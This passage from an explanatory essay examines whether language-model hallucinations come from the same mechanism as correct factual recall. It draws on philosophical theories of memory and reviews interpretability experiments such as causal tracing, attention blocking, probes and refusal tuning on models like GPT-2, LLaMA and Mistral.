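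One of his reasons is that a trace can contribute too little. A patient known as SD, who had suffered a severe head injury, said that he had won a running race the day before and that his prize was "a piece of meat which was put on my right knee". SD had been a runner and had once injured his right knee in a race, so real memories had gone into the story. Michaelian also imagines a confabulating patient whose account of yesterday draws on one genuine trace, of a conversation with his wife, but who invents where it took place and what they talked about. Even if these inventions happened to be true, he wouldn't be remembering the conversation.

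This is a problem for the rows of the table. Answers can use more or less stored information, and every answer probably uses some. Even "Portland" reflects what the model learned about American names and cities.

Michaelian classifies memory errors by three conditions: whether the result is accurate, whether the process that produced it is reliable, and whether the person contributed some of the content instead of taking it all from an outside source such as a diary (*internality*). Remembering meets all three. Misremembering is internal and reliable but inaccurate. Confabulation is internal and unreliable, whether or not the result is true. Relearning fails the internality condition, and its result can also be true or false, depending on the source.

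He also separates faults in producing a scene from faults in monitoring it. In a "lost in the mall" experiment, someone imagines an event because a psychologist asks them to, and goes wrong only later, by taking the imagined scene for a memory. SD's system went wrong earlier, while it was building the scene. A language model could likewise fail by computing a bad candidate answer or by not withholding one, and the two failures might require different remedies.

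Bernecker objects that the simulation theory leaves the reliability of memory unexplained. If no causal process connects memories with past events, it is remarkable that the two match so often. Michaelian answers that people may also be fairly good at imagining the future, which can't have left any traces in them. Any such accuracy must come from general expectations about how things usually go, and these could explain some of memory's reliability too.

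Both kinds of explanation could be true of language models. A model asked for the first language of an obscure person named Kenji Tanaka could answer "Japanese" from the name alone. It would have no stored information about him, so a causal theorist would say it confabulated. But this method is right often enough that calling the answer lucky seems too harsh, and a simulation theorist could treat it as the product of a reliable process.

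Human memory does something similar. People who have studied a picture often remember seeing a little more of the scene than it showed, and what they add is usually accurate. Bernecker cites this effect, which psychologists call boundary extension, as an example of a confabulation that a reliable process produces. But earlier in the same paper he lists it among the processes that genuine memory allows. A simulation theorist can say it is part of ordinary remembering.

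Judging reliability also requires deciding what counts as one process, which philosophers call the generality problem. Michaelian treats reliability as a tendency of a process, so a person's overall number of errors doesn't settle it. If "answering factual questions" is a single process in a language model, recall and hallucination both come from it and share its reliability. If answering questions about famous people is one process and answering questions about strangers is another, the first may be reliable and the second very unreliable. Whether two answers came from the same process therefore depends on how broadly we define the process.

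### Six levels of comparison

Two outputs of a model can be alike at some levels and different at others:

| Level | Evidence that they are the same | Evidence that they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Training rewarded both kinds of answer by the same rule | A later round of training used a different rule for one kind |
| Architecture | Both pass through the same layers and the same arithmetic | One relies on separate machinery, such as a search tool |
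| Circuit used | Blocking the same components disrupts both | Blocking some components disrupts one and spares the other |
| Internal state | Probes can't tell the hidden states apart on new subjects | A probe can, and changing what it reads changes the answer |
| Causal link to the training data | Both would have changed to match if the relevant text had been different | Only one would have |
| Truth | Both are true, or both are false | One is true and the other false |

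When a single model answers from its weights, the objective and the architecture are normally the same for every answer. Recall is true and hallucination is false by definition, but an answer's truth can change while nothing inside the model does, as with Ana's belief about the rain. The disagreement about mechanism is therefore about whether recall and hallucination differ in their circuit, internal state or link to the training data.

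A circuit is the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour. Suppose that stopping the last position from attending to "Obama" removed both a correct "Honolulu" and an incorrect "Chicago", while stopping it from attending to "Johnston" barely affected "Portland". Recall would then share a circuit with one kind of hallucination but not the other, so it would be wrong to answer simply yes or no to whether hallucination is a distinct mechanism.

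*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions and a further test for internal states. In its example of grammatical number, a model should follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because "keys" is plural. The *information condition* is that a probe can read from the hidden states whether the subject is singular or plural. The *use condition* is that the model relies on this information, so that erasing it makes the model choose wrong verbs.

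The further test applies to errors. If a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe decodes "plural" from the hidden state at that point. If it does, and shifting the hidden state towards "singular" corrects the verb, the error probably came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago could be making the same kind of error, with a hidden state that represents Chicago as his birthplace. It could also output "Chicago" because a later layer lost the correct answer, "Honolulu", from the hidden state.

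At this level, a probe's failure to separate recall from hallucination is weaker evidence than a success, because another probe might separate them. But a probe that separates Obama prompts from Johnston prompts may only have learned to tell the names apart, so it also has to work on new subjects.

Millière and Buckner add that even a state that meets both conditions may not be a representation that can be right or wrong. If a cell in a frog's brain fires for flies and sometimes for bees, its response to bees could be interpreted as an error or as correct detection of "flies or bees". Many philosophers choose between these interpretations by asking what the cell is *for*. Evolution may have preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies. Likewise, training could have preserved a model's hidden state because it helped the model predict text about, say, birthplaces.

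Bernecker's test applies at the level of the causal link to the training data. An experimenter would change the sentences about Obama's birthplace, retrain the model, and see whether its answer changed to match. Repeating this for each fact would be extremely expensive for a large model. This level still matters because two answers could come from the same circuit but differ in how they depend on the training data. Similarly, a disjunctivist thinks that seeing a bush differs from hallucinating one, even when the brain activity is identical.

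### Is everything a model produces a hallucination?

People who work with language models sometimes say that all of a model's output is hallucination and that some of it happens to be true. They argue that the model is trained to predict the next token, that the same arithmetic produces every answer, and that nothing in the computation checks an answer against the world.

This is correct about the objective and the architecture, but it doesn't follow that true and false answers are alike at the other levels. Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the *redescription fallacy*: because a model was trained to predict tokens, people conclude that predicting tokens is all it does. They point out that developers train models further for purposes other than prediction. A learning objective also shapes a system without fully describing how the finished system works.

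In one example, researchers trained a transformer only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to flip one piece, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. So a model trained only to predict the next move had learned to track the board itself. Later work suggests that it did so with many local rules of thumb, some of which conflicted, rather than a single procedure. Othello is also a small, closed world, so the result doesn't show that a model keeps track of people's birthplaces in the same way.

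Michaelian accepts that if remembering is a kind of imagining, then all memories are, in a loose sense, partly confabulated. But he thinks a healthy person's way of making things up is much more likely to produce the truth than SD's. If we called all memories confabulations, we would need another word for what was wrong with SD. Calling everything a model produces a hallucination creates the same problem.

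### Bullshit and the compass

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater want to replace the word "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, their article in Scientific American, contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose eyes normally tell him about the world but fail when he sees a dagger that isn't there. They argue that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so it is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

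According to this claim, the same process produces both truths and falsehoods. That process was never directed at truth, so the falsehoods are not breakdowns in it.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, such as wanting to impress. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody would call that bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues can answer that they use a weaker notion of bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. But a program's lack of concern seems to follow simply from its inability to care about anything, and we learn little from it about how the program's answers relate to the facts.

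Routledge argues more convincingly that something can track the truth indirectly. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. How well probability tracks truth depends on the training text and later training.

The compass comparison is even better than Routledge makes it. Near the magnetic pole, a compass responds to the field as it always does, but its needle can point far from true north because the field there is a poor guide to north. A model's errors about obscure people could be similar, produced by the same mechanism as its correct answers but with less in the training text to connect its output with the facts. If so, the bullshit view would be right that the process is the same but wrong that it has nothing to do with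 truth.

One could still object that a compass is *for* finding north, whereas a language model is only for producing plausible text. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) uses philosophical theories of function to work out what models are for. Millière and Buckner report one argument that truth is among a model's purposes. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and since people prefer accurate answers, this training may favour internal states that help the model get facts right. The argument has some force, but raters can reward only what looks accurate to them, and a confident invention about Brenda Johnston may look accurate.

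### Words without propositions

*Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) argues that models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of a proposition as true or false. A proposition, such as *that Paris is the capital of France*, can be true or false, but a word or token can't. Mácha argues that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, so truth can't constrain what they produce. On this view, a model differs from Frankfurt's bullshitter, who could choose to be truthful, because it has no notion of truth to disregard.

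He reaches this conclusion partly by finding other explanations incomplete:

- There is a mathematical proof that, for any language model, one can define a standard of correct answers that it will violate on infinitely many inputs. Mácha accepts the proof, but it relies on a kind of self-reference, and models also fail on questions that involve none.
- Random selection of tokens can't be the main cause, he thinks, because always taking the most probable one would make a model rigid and overconfident without curing it.
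- Like Kalai and colleagues, he thinks that errors in the training text can't explain every falsehood.

His remedy is to build simple propositions into the basic layer of vectors from which a model starts.

The weak step in the argument is from tokens to the trained model. A model's input doesn't determine what its middle layers represent. For example, a model trained on records of Othello moves can represent the board, even though the records contain no picture of it. Experiments like those Millière and Buckner describe can test whether hidden states represent truth, and the evidence so far is mixed.

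Even if Mácha is right that the model lacks this representation, the model also lacks it when it answers correctly. Its absence could explain why nothing stops a false answer, but not why the model gets Obama right and Johnston wrong. People who study a word list have a concept of truth, and they still falsely remember "sleep". A thermometer can show the correct temperature without representing anything as true, and stored information could likewise make a model's answer correct without an internal label marking it as true.

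### Hallucination without experience

One objection to these comparisons is that a language model has no experiences to classify. When Ana hallucinates, she has a subjective experience. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a model's hallucinations, so far, correspond to no underlying mental state or subjective experience and come from probabilistic mechanisms instead. Mácha similarly objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model perceives things, and that it knows the truth and has merely misperceived it.

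The objection does limit what one can borrow from the philosophy of perception. Naive realism and the common kind claim are about what experiences are made of, so they don't apply to a system without experiences. A model also has no point of view from which a hallucination and a correct answer could seem alike. At most, one can ask whether its later layers or a probe can distinguish the two.

The theories of memory depend less on experience. Bernecker's test requires an earlier representation and a later one that depends on it. Michaelian defines reliability as a tendency to produce accurate results, which an unconscious machine can have. Both define confabulation for people who seem to themselves to remember, and a language model may give a fluent answer without seeming to itself to remember anything. But we can still ask whether stored information produced that answer and whether different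 training text would have changed it, because these are questions about cause and effect, not about what the model experiences.

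## The steps by which a model retrieves a fact, and where they can break

To find out whether stored information produced an answer, researchers intervene in the model's computation. Most start from an account of factual recall that took shape in 2022 and 2023, in experiments on small models of the GPT family. It distinguishes the subject of a question from the relation, which is the kind of fact asked for, and the attribute, which is the answer. Recall then has three steps:

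1. At the last token of the subject's name, early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state. For "Barack Obama", this might include Honolulu, Chicago, law and the presidency.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "was born in the city of", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In upper layers, attention heads at the last position extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's hidden state.

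### Causal tracing

The main evidence for the first step came from a method called causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to 1,000 factual statements. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the experimenters save every hidden state.
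- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

If putting back a single hidden state makes "Seattle" much more probable again, the answer depends on something in that state.

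On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward block at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model is still processing its name.

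They tested this by editing the weights of a single feed-forward block, for example to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The new association could have overridden an old one stored elsewhere, so this result does not prove that the block stored the original fact. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that the layer causal tracing identifies is largely unrelated to the layer where edits work best.

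The layer where causal tracing locates a fact also changes with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing places the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third phrasing. These are only a few examples, but they count against the idea that each fact has a fixed layer.

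Causal tracing is also limited because it shows that the model uses a hidden state but not what the state contains. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method as relying almost wholly on use rather than information. Restoring a state might bring back "Seattle" because the state contains the city, or only because it identifies the Space Needle well enough for later layers to find the city.

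### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information gets from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer open model, using about 1,200 prompts for each. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words across several neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

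Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information from the subject does.

Geva and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what the subject's hidden state contained. They treated the state as if it came from the final layer and computed a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 top tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30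 per cent.

They used the same lens on the third step. For 68 per cent of prompts to GPT-2, attention's update to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token in at least one layer. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention had done more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

### Adding up weak contributions

A model can also output an answer that no single component ranks first. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) explains how, mainly from experiments on Pythia-2.8b, another small open model. Because layers update the hidden state by addition, one can estimate how much each component adds to each token's logit.

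For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Summing Up the Facts" identifies four kinds of contribution to the model's answer. *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of tokens connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". *Relation heads* attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. *Mixed heads* do both, and feed-forward blocks at the last position raise the scores of countries in general. The model outputs "Italy" because all four contributions raise its score.

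Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and the program always subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 each score −0.5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

Subject heads can "misfire", as Chughtai and colleagues put it. A head that extracts sports raises "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This does little harm, because nothing else in the prompt supports a sport. But Honolulu and Chicago are both cities, so a prompt that asks for Obama's birthplace gives both of them support. With invented numbers, the logits might add up like this:

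| Source of the contribution | Honolulu | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 |
| Relation heads and feed-forward blocks | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5 |

The model answers "Honolulu". If the mixed heads had added only 0.5, Honolulu's total would have been 4.5 and the model would have answered "Chicago". The same components would have produced either answer, with only the size of one contribution changed.

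The evidence for this account is limited. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small dataset by hand and counted a prompt as answered correctly if the right token was among the model's top ten predictions. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### What later work has revised

The three-step account is still the usual starting point. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a version of it the "canonical picture" and lists additive recall among its refinements. More recent experiments support the order of the steps but make it much harder to say where a fact is stored.

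In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested the order in four newer models by copying the hidden state at the last position from one prompt into another. For example, the state from a prompt about the language of Japan might be copied into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model answers "French", the copied state supplied only the relation. If it answers "Japanese", the state also supplied the answer for Japan.

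Copies from middle layers mostly produced answers like "French", and copies from late layers mostly produced answers like "Japanese". In Llama-3-8B, the relation began to transfer at about layer 10 and the subject at about layer 20. The subject's information was available much earlier at its own position. When Agarwal exchanged early-layer hidden states there, the answer changed to match the new subject 90 to 100 per cent of the time. His prompts were simple, and some asked for plurals or past tenses instead of facts about the world.

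Models may differ in which part of a layer does the enriching. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that early attention matters more in Alibaba's Qwen models than in GPT models. But its experiments partly conflict. In one Qwen model, removing the attention layer that had seemed most important reduced the effect of restoring the subject's hidden state by only 8 per cent, while removing the corresponding feed-forward layer reduced it by 84 per cent. Attention looked essential only when the researchers switched it off in five consecutive layers, and that test measured how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject, not whether its answer was right. Early attention probably contributes more in Qwen models, but the results don't clearly show that it replaces the feed-forward blocks.

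The largest revision comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). The researchers looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts that LLaMA 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B answered correctly.

The researchers first froze the subject's hidden state at some layer, so that later layers couldn't update it. On average, the model could still answer correctly if they froze it at about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA, or layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then skipped layers before that point. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they filled the skipped layers with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it hadn't needed those layers to process Merkel's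 name.

Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In LLaMA, 33 per cent of the paths skipped at least one layer, as did 79 per cent in Qwen. For about 80 per cent of facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper, that could produce the same answer. It is therefore misleading to picture Merkel's mother tongue as an entry in one feed-forward block. But Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model uses these backup routes when nobody interferes with it.

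The steps also overlap. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers of LLaMA only the finished hidden state for the subject, the model failed to produce the right answer in 44.5 per cent of cases. In those cases, later positions apparently needed information from the subject before the model had finished enriching the subject's hidden state.

Selection also happens before the last step. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts whose answer depends on a stated time, so several answers compete for the same subject and relation. The model selects among them partly in the subject's hidden state and partly at the last position, and the two contributions are roughly additive.

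A mathematical result also suggests that one hidden state could hold many competing attributes. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can store a random fact for each of N subjects under each of R relations, using vectors whose dimension grows only in proportion to R log N. Each subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a small feed-forward block selects the one that the relation calls for. The proof shows that this arrangement is possible, but large models may not use it, since real facts aren't random and real models have many layers.

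### Two places where recall can fail

Meng's and Geva's teams traced only facts that the models got right. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to errors. They gave three models, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries from ParaRel, a collection of facts in many phrasings.

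They sorted the errors by what the feed-forward blocks had added at the subject's last token. They used the logit lens to rank every token in the vocabulary at each layer. If the true answer never reached the top 1 per cent, they called the error an *enrichment* hallucination, because the model had retrieved too little about the subject. They called the other errors *extraction* hallucinations, because the true answer had reached the top 1 per cent but attention in the upper layers had failed to select it.

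| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of errors due to enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Share of errors due to extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues tested whether these parts caused the errors by adding noise to the subject until the model ranked the true answer above its original false one. They then put back outputs from the original run one at a time to see which ones restored the error. The outputs that did so came mostly from lower feed-forward blocks at the subject for enrichment hallucinations, and from upper attention at the last position for extraction hallucinations.

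In extraction hallucinations, the subject was strongly associated with the true answer and even more strongly with the false one, as Obama might be with Honolulu and Chicago. In enrichment hallucinations, both associations were weak. The groups therefore resemble associated and unassociated hallucinations, although Yu and colleagues divided them by the rank of the true answer, not by how much the false answer depended on the subject.

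The causal test makes it likely that errors can arise at both places, but the percentages are less trustworthy. The 1 per cent cutoff is arbitrary, and in Llama-2 it separates a true answer ranked 319th from one ranked 321st. GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the same text and answered about the same number of queries correctly, yet GPT-J has more than twice the share of enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J lacks general knowledge, but then it would probably have answered fewer queries correctly than Pythia. The difference might instead arise because the logit lens, which only approximates what early layers contain, is less accurate for GPT-J's feed-forward blocks.

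It is also unclear which type of error comes with more uncertainty. Yu and colleagues write that model uncertainty was higher for enrichment errors, but the average they report is higher for extraction errors (4.76) than for enrichment errors (4.54).

### Attention to the subject as a sign of accuracy

If the last position has to draw on the subject's hidden state, weak attention to the subject might signal an error. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in *Attention Satisfies* (2023) on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts. When asked for the birth years of basketball players, the models were right more often if attention to the player's name was strong.

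They then trained a simple probe to predict errors using only the attention weights on the subject. The table shows the probe's AUROC for the largest model, alongside those of two other predictors: the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and the subject's popularity, measured by the number of links on its Wikidata page.

| Question | Attention | Model's probability | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
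| Birth year of a basketball player | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Founding year of a football team | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Director of a film | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| A person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | not measured |
| A person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | not measured |

Attention helps predict whether an answer is accurate, and for citizenship and mother tongue it does so much better than the model's own probability. In the two smaller models, attention in the first half of the layers usually predicted errors about as well as attention in all of them.

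The subject's fame may explain some of this. Models make fewer mistakes about well-known subjects, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity fairly well from the attention weights. Attention was hardly better than popularity at predicting errors about football teams, but it was much better for films, so fame can't be the whole explanation.

They also didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answers. Weak attention could cause an error by failing to pass on the subject's information. It could also be a symptom of an earlier failure, if a poorly enriched hidden state gives attention heads little to respond to. The models sometimes attended strongly to the subject and still got the answer wrong, as one would expect when the subject is strongly associated with the wrong city.

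### The dry pump and the leaking pump

Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In an enrichment error, the model has little information about the subject to retrieve, so recall can fail even if every step works. In an extraction error, the true answer is available but doesn't reach the output. On this view, neither error requires a separate mechanism, and a hallucination is ordinary recall working badly.

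Unlike the leaking pump, however, a model that answers "Chicago" may have no broken part to repair. In the invented example with Honolulu and Chicago, the heads do what they do in correct recall, but the wrong city gets a slightly higher total. Training adjusted the heads' contributions to give good predictions across a huge body of text, which doesn't guarantee the right total for every prompt. One can still call the wrong answer a failure of recall.

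The dry pump is a worse match, because it delivers nothing, while a model always has a most probable next token. When the prompt asks where Brenda Johnston was born, relation heads and feed-forward blocks can raise the probability of city names even if the subject contributes almost nothing. If the model has learned her birthplace, that information contributes most to the answer, but without it these other components can still lead the model to name a city.

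Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on how broadly "mechanism" is defined, which is the generality problem again. If a mechanism is the set of components at work, the guess "Portland" may use only components that correct recall also uses. But if it is the retrieval of information about the subject, a guess that doesn't use such information was produced by a different mechanism. The case for a distinct mechanism would be stronger if some component acted only when recall failed. The signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones are one candidate. A simpler test is to block attention to "Brenda Johnston" and see whether "Portland" becomes less probable.

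## Wrong answers that use the retrieval pathway and wrong answers that bypass it

Cheang and colleagues ran essentially this test on LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size, using 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They recorded each model's most probable answer, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed.

Every prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues left out places because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country, and they left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from a name. The birthplace prompts about Obama and Johnston therefore illustrate the idea but aren't a type of question they tested.

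### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

To measure the change in output, Cheang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If P is the model's output before blocking, Q is its output afterwards, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = sum of P(i) × log₂(P(i) / M(i)) over all tokens i

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and 1 if no token has a positive probability both before and after blocking. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking attention to "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90 to 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.53. If blocking attention to "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 60 to 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.007.

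Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this standard, 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors were associated. The standard is demanding because an error has to depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. All other errors are classed as unassociated, so some of these probably still depended a fair amount on information about the subject.

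### What associated errors have in common with correct answers

Cheang and colleagues then intervened at each of the three retrieval steps. For correct answers, the output changed most when they corrupted the subject's hidden states in early layers, blocked attention to the subject in middle layers, or corrupted the last position in late layers. Associated errors showed the same pattern, but the interventions had much less effect on unassociated errors.

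They also measured the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the subject's hidden state. Names that appear often in training tend to produce hidden states with larger norms. In LLaMA, the average norm was almost the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to about 5 per cent smaller for unassociated errors. This may be because the weights in the feed-forward blocks respond most strongly to inputs along certain directions, and the subjects of unassociated errors aligned less well with those directions.

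Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last position by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In early layers, the average similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The researchers interpret this to mean that information about each subject had pushed the states apart in the first two groups, while the states for unassociated errors still mostly reflected the wording of the question.

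The paper also reports a silhouette score, because two groups can be equally scattered and still occupy different regions. The score is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers, and associated errors scored 0.002.

The difference between the kinds of error is related to fame. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. These are LLaMA's results for the two extremes:

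| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

A model that has stored almost no information about a person has few associations that could lead to a wrong answer. As it stores more, it gets more answers right, but it also has more wrong names and dates to confuse with the right ones.

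### Detection and refusal

If hidden states mainly reflect how much a model draws on what it knows about the subject, a probe should detect unassociated errors easily and associated errors poorly. Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity. The table gives the AUROC of each detector on LLaMA's answers:

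| Detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's results were similar, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the probe at the last position. The attention results limit how far the finding of Yuksekgonul and colleagues applies. Weak attention to the subject is a good sign of an unassociated error, but the model attends to the subject about as strongly when it makes an associated error as when it is right.

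At a cutoff of 0.5, the last-position probe detected 87 per cent of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of correct answers. For associated errors, it detected 60 per cent and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which aims to teach a model to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained LLaMA further on 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, now paired with refusals, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, 28 per cent of questions that had led to associated errors, and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly. Its refusals therefore did not usefully separate associated errors from correct answers.

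Training on associated errors worked badly even for associated errors. The model refused 33 per cent of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues think that the hidden states behind associated errors vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern.

Of every 100 questions about the most popular subjects, LLaMA answers 52 correctly and makes 14 associated errors and 34 unassociated ones. A filter that removed all the unassociated errors and nothing else would leave 66 answers, 14 of them wrong. The error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 48 per cent to about 21 per cent, the lowest rate that filtering out unassociated errors can achieve.

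Real refusal tuning would do worse. If the refusal rates above held for these subjects, the model would still give about 37 correct answers, 10 associated errors and 6 unassociated errors. About 30 per cent of its answers would be wrong, and it would have refused 15 questions it otherwise answers correctly.

Across the whole dataset, the perfect filter would leave 1,406 wrong answers out of 4,912, or 29 per cent. That is higher than the 21 per cent for the most popular subjects and the roughly 17 per cent for the least popular, so the share is presumably higher than both for the subjects in between. The model may have learned to recognise these people without learning many facts about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish family of models, similarly reports that the models recognise a name long before they have reliable facts about the person.

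### Does the result follow from the labels?

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend heavily on attention to the subject, so finding that dependence in these errors is partly circular. They acknowledge this but reply that corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last position also affects associated errors and correct answers similarly, and that they used neither intervention to assign the labels.

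This helps less than it seems to. The subject's hidden states can influence the answer only if later positions attend to them, so if blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the hidden states usually makes little difference either. The last position is also a poor test, because every answer, true or false, depends on the hidden state there.

The length of the subject's hidden state and the number of Wikipedia views are better evidence, because measuring them doesn't involve changing the output and neither was used in the labelling. On both measures, associated errors resemble correct answers much more than unassociated errors do. The model had therefore probably learned a good deal about the subjects of its associated errors, but this doesn't show that the same attention heads would have extracted both the right father and the wrong one.

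The labelling may also have selected for confidence. Blocking the subject can greatly lower an answer's probability when the model puts 90 per cent on one name, but it may change little when the model spreads its probability over hundreds of names. The associated group therefore probably contains a large share of the confident errors, which would help explain why the probability of an answer fails to separate this group from correct answers.

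### The correct answers that nobody sorted

Cheang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by their dependence on the subject but put all the correct answers in one group, although the two-by-two table of model answers separates correct recall from lucky guesses. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. Cheang and colleagues would have called those answers unassociated if they had been wrong.

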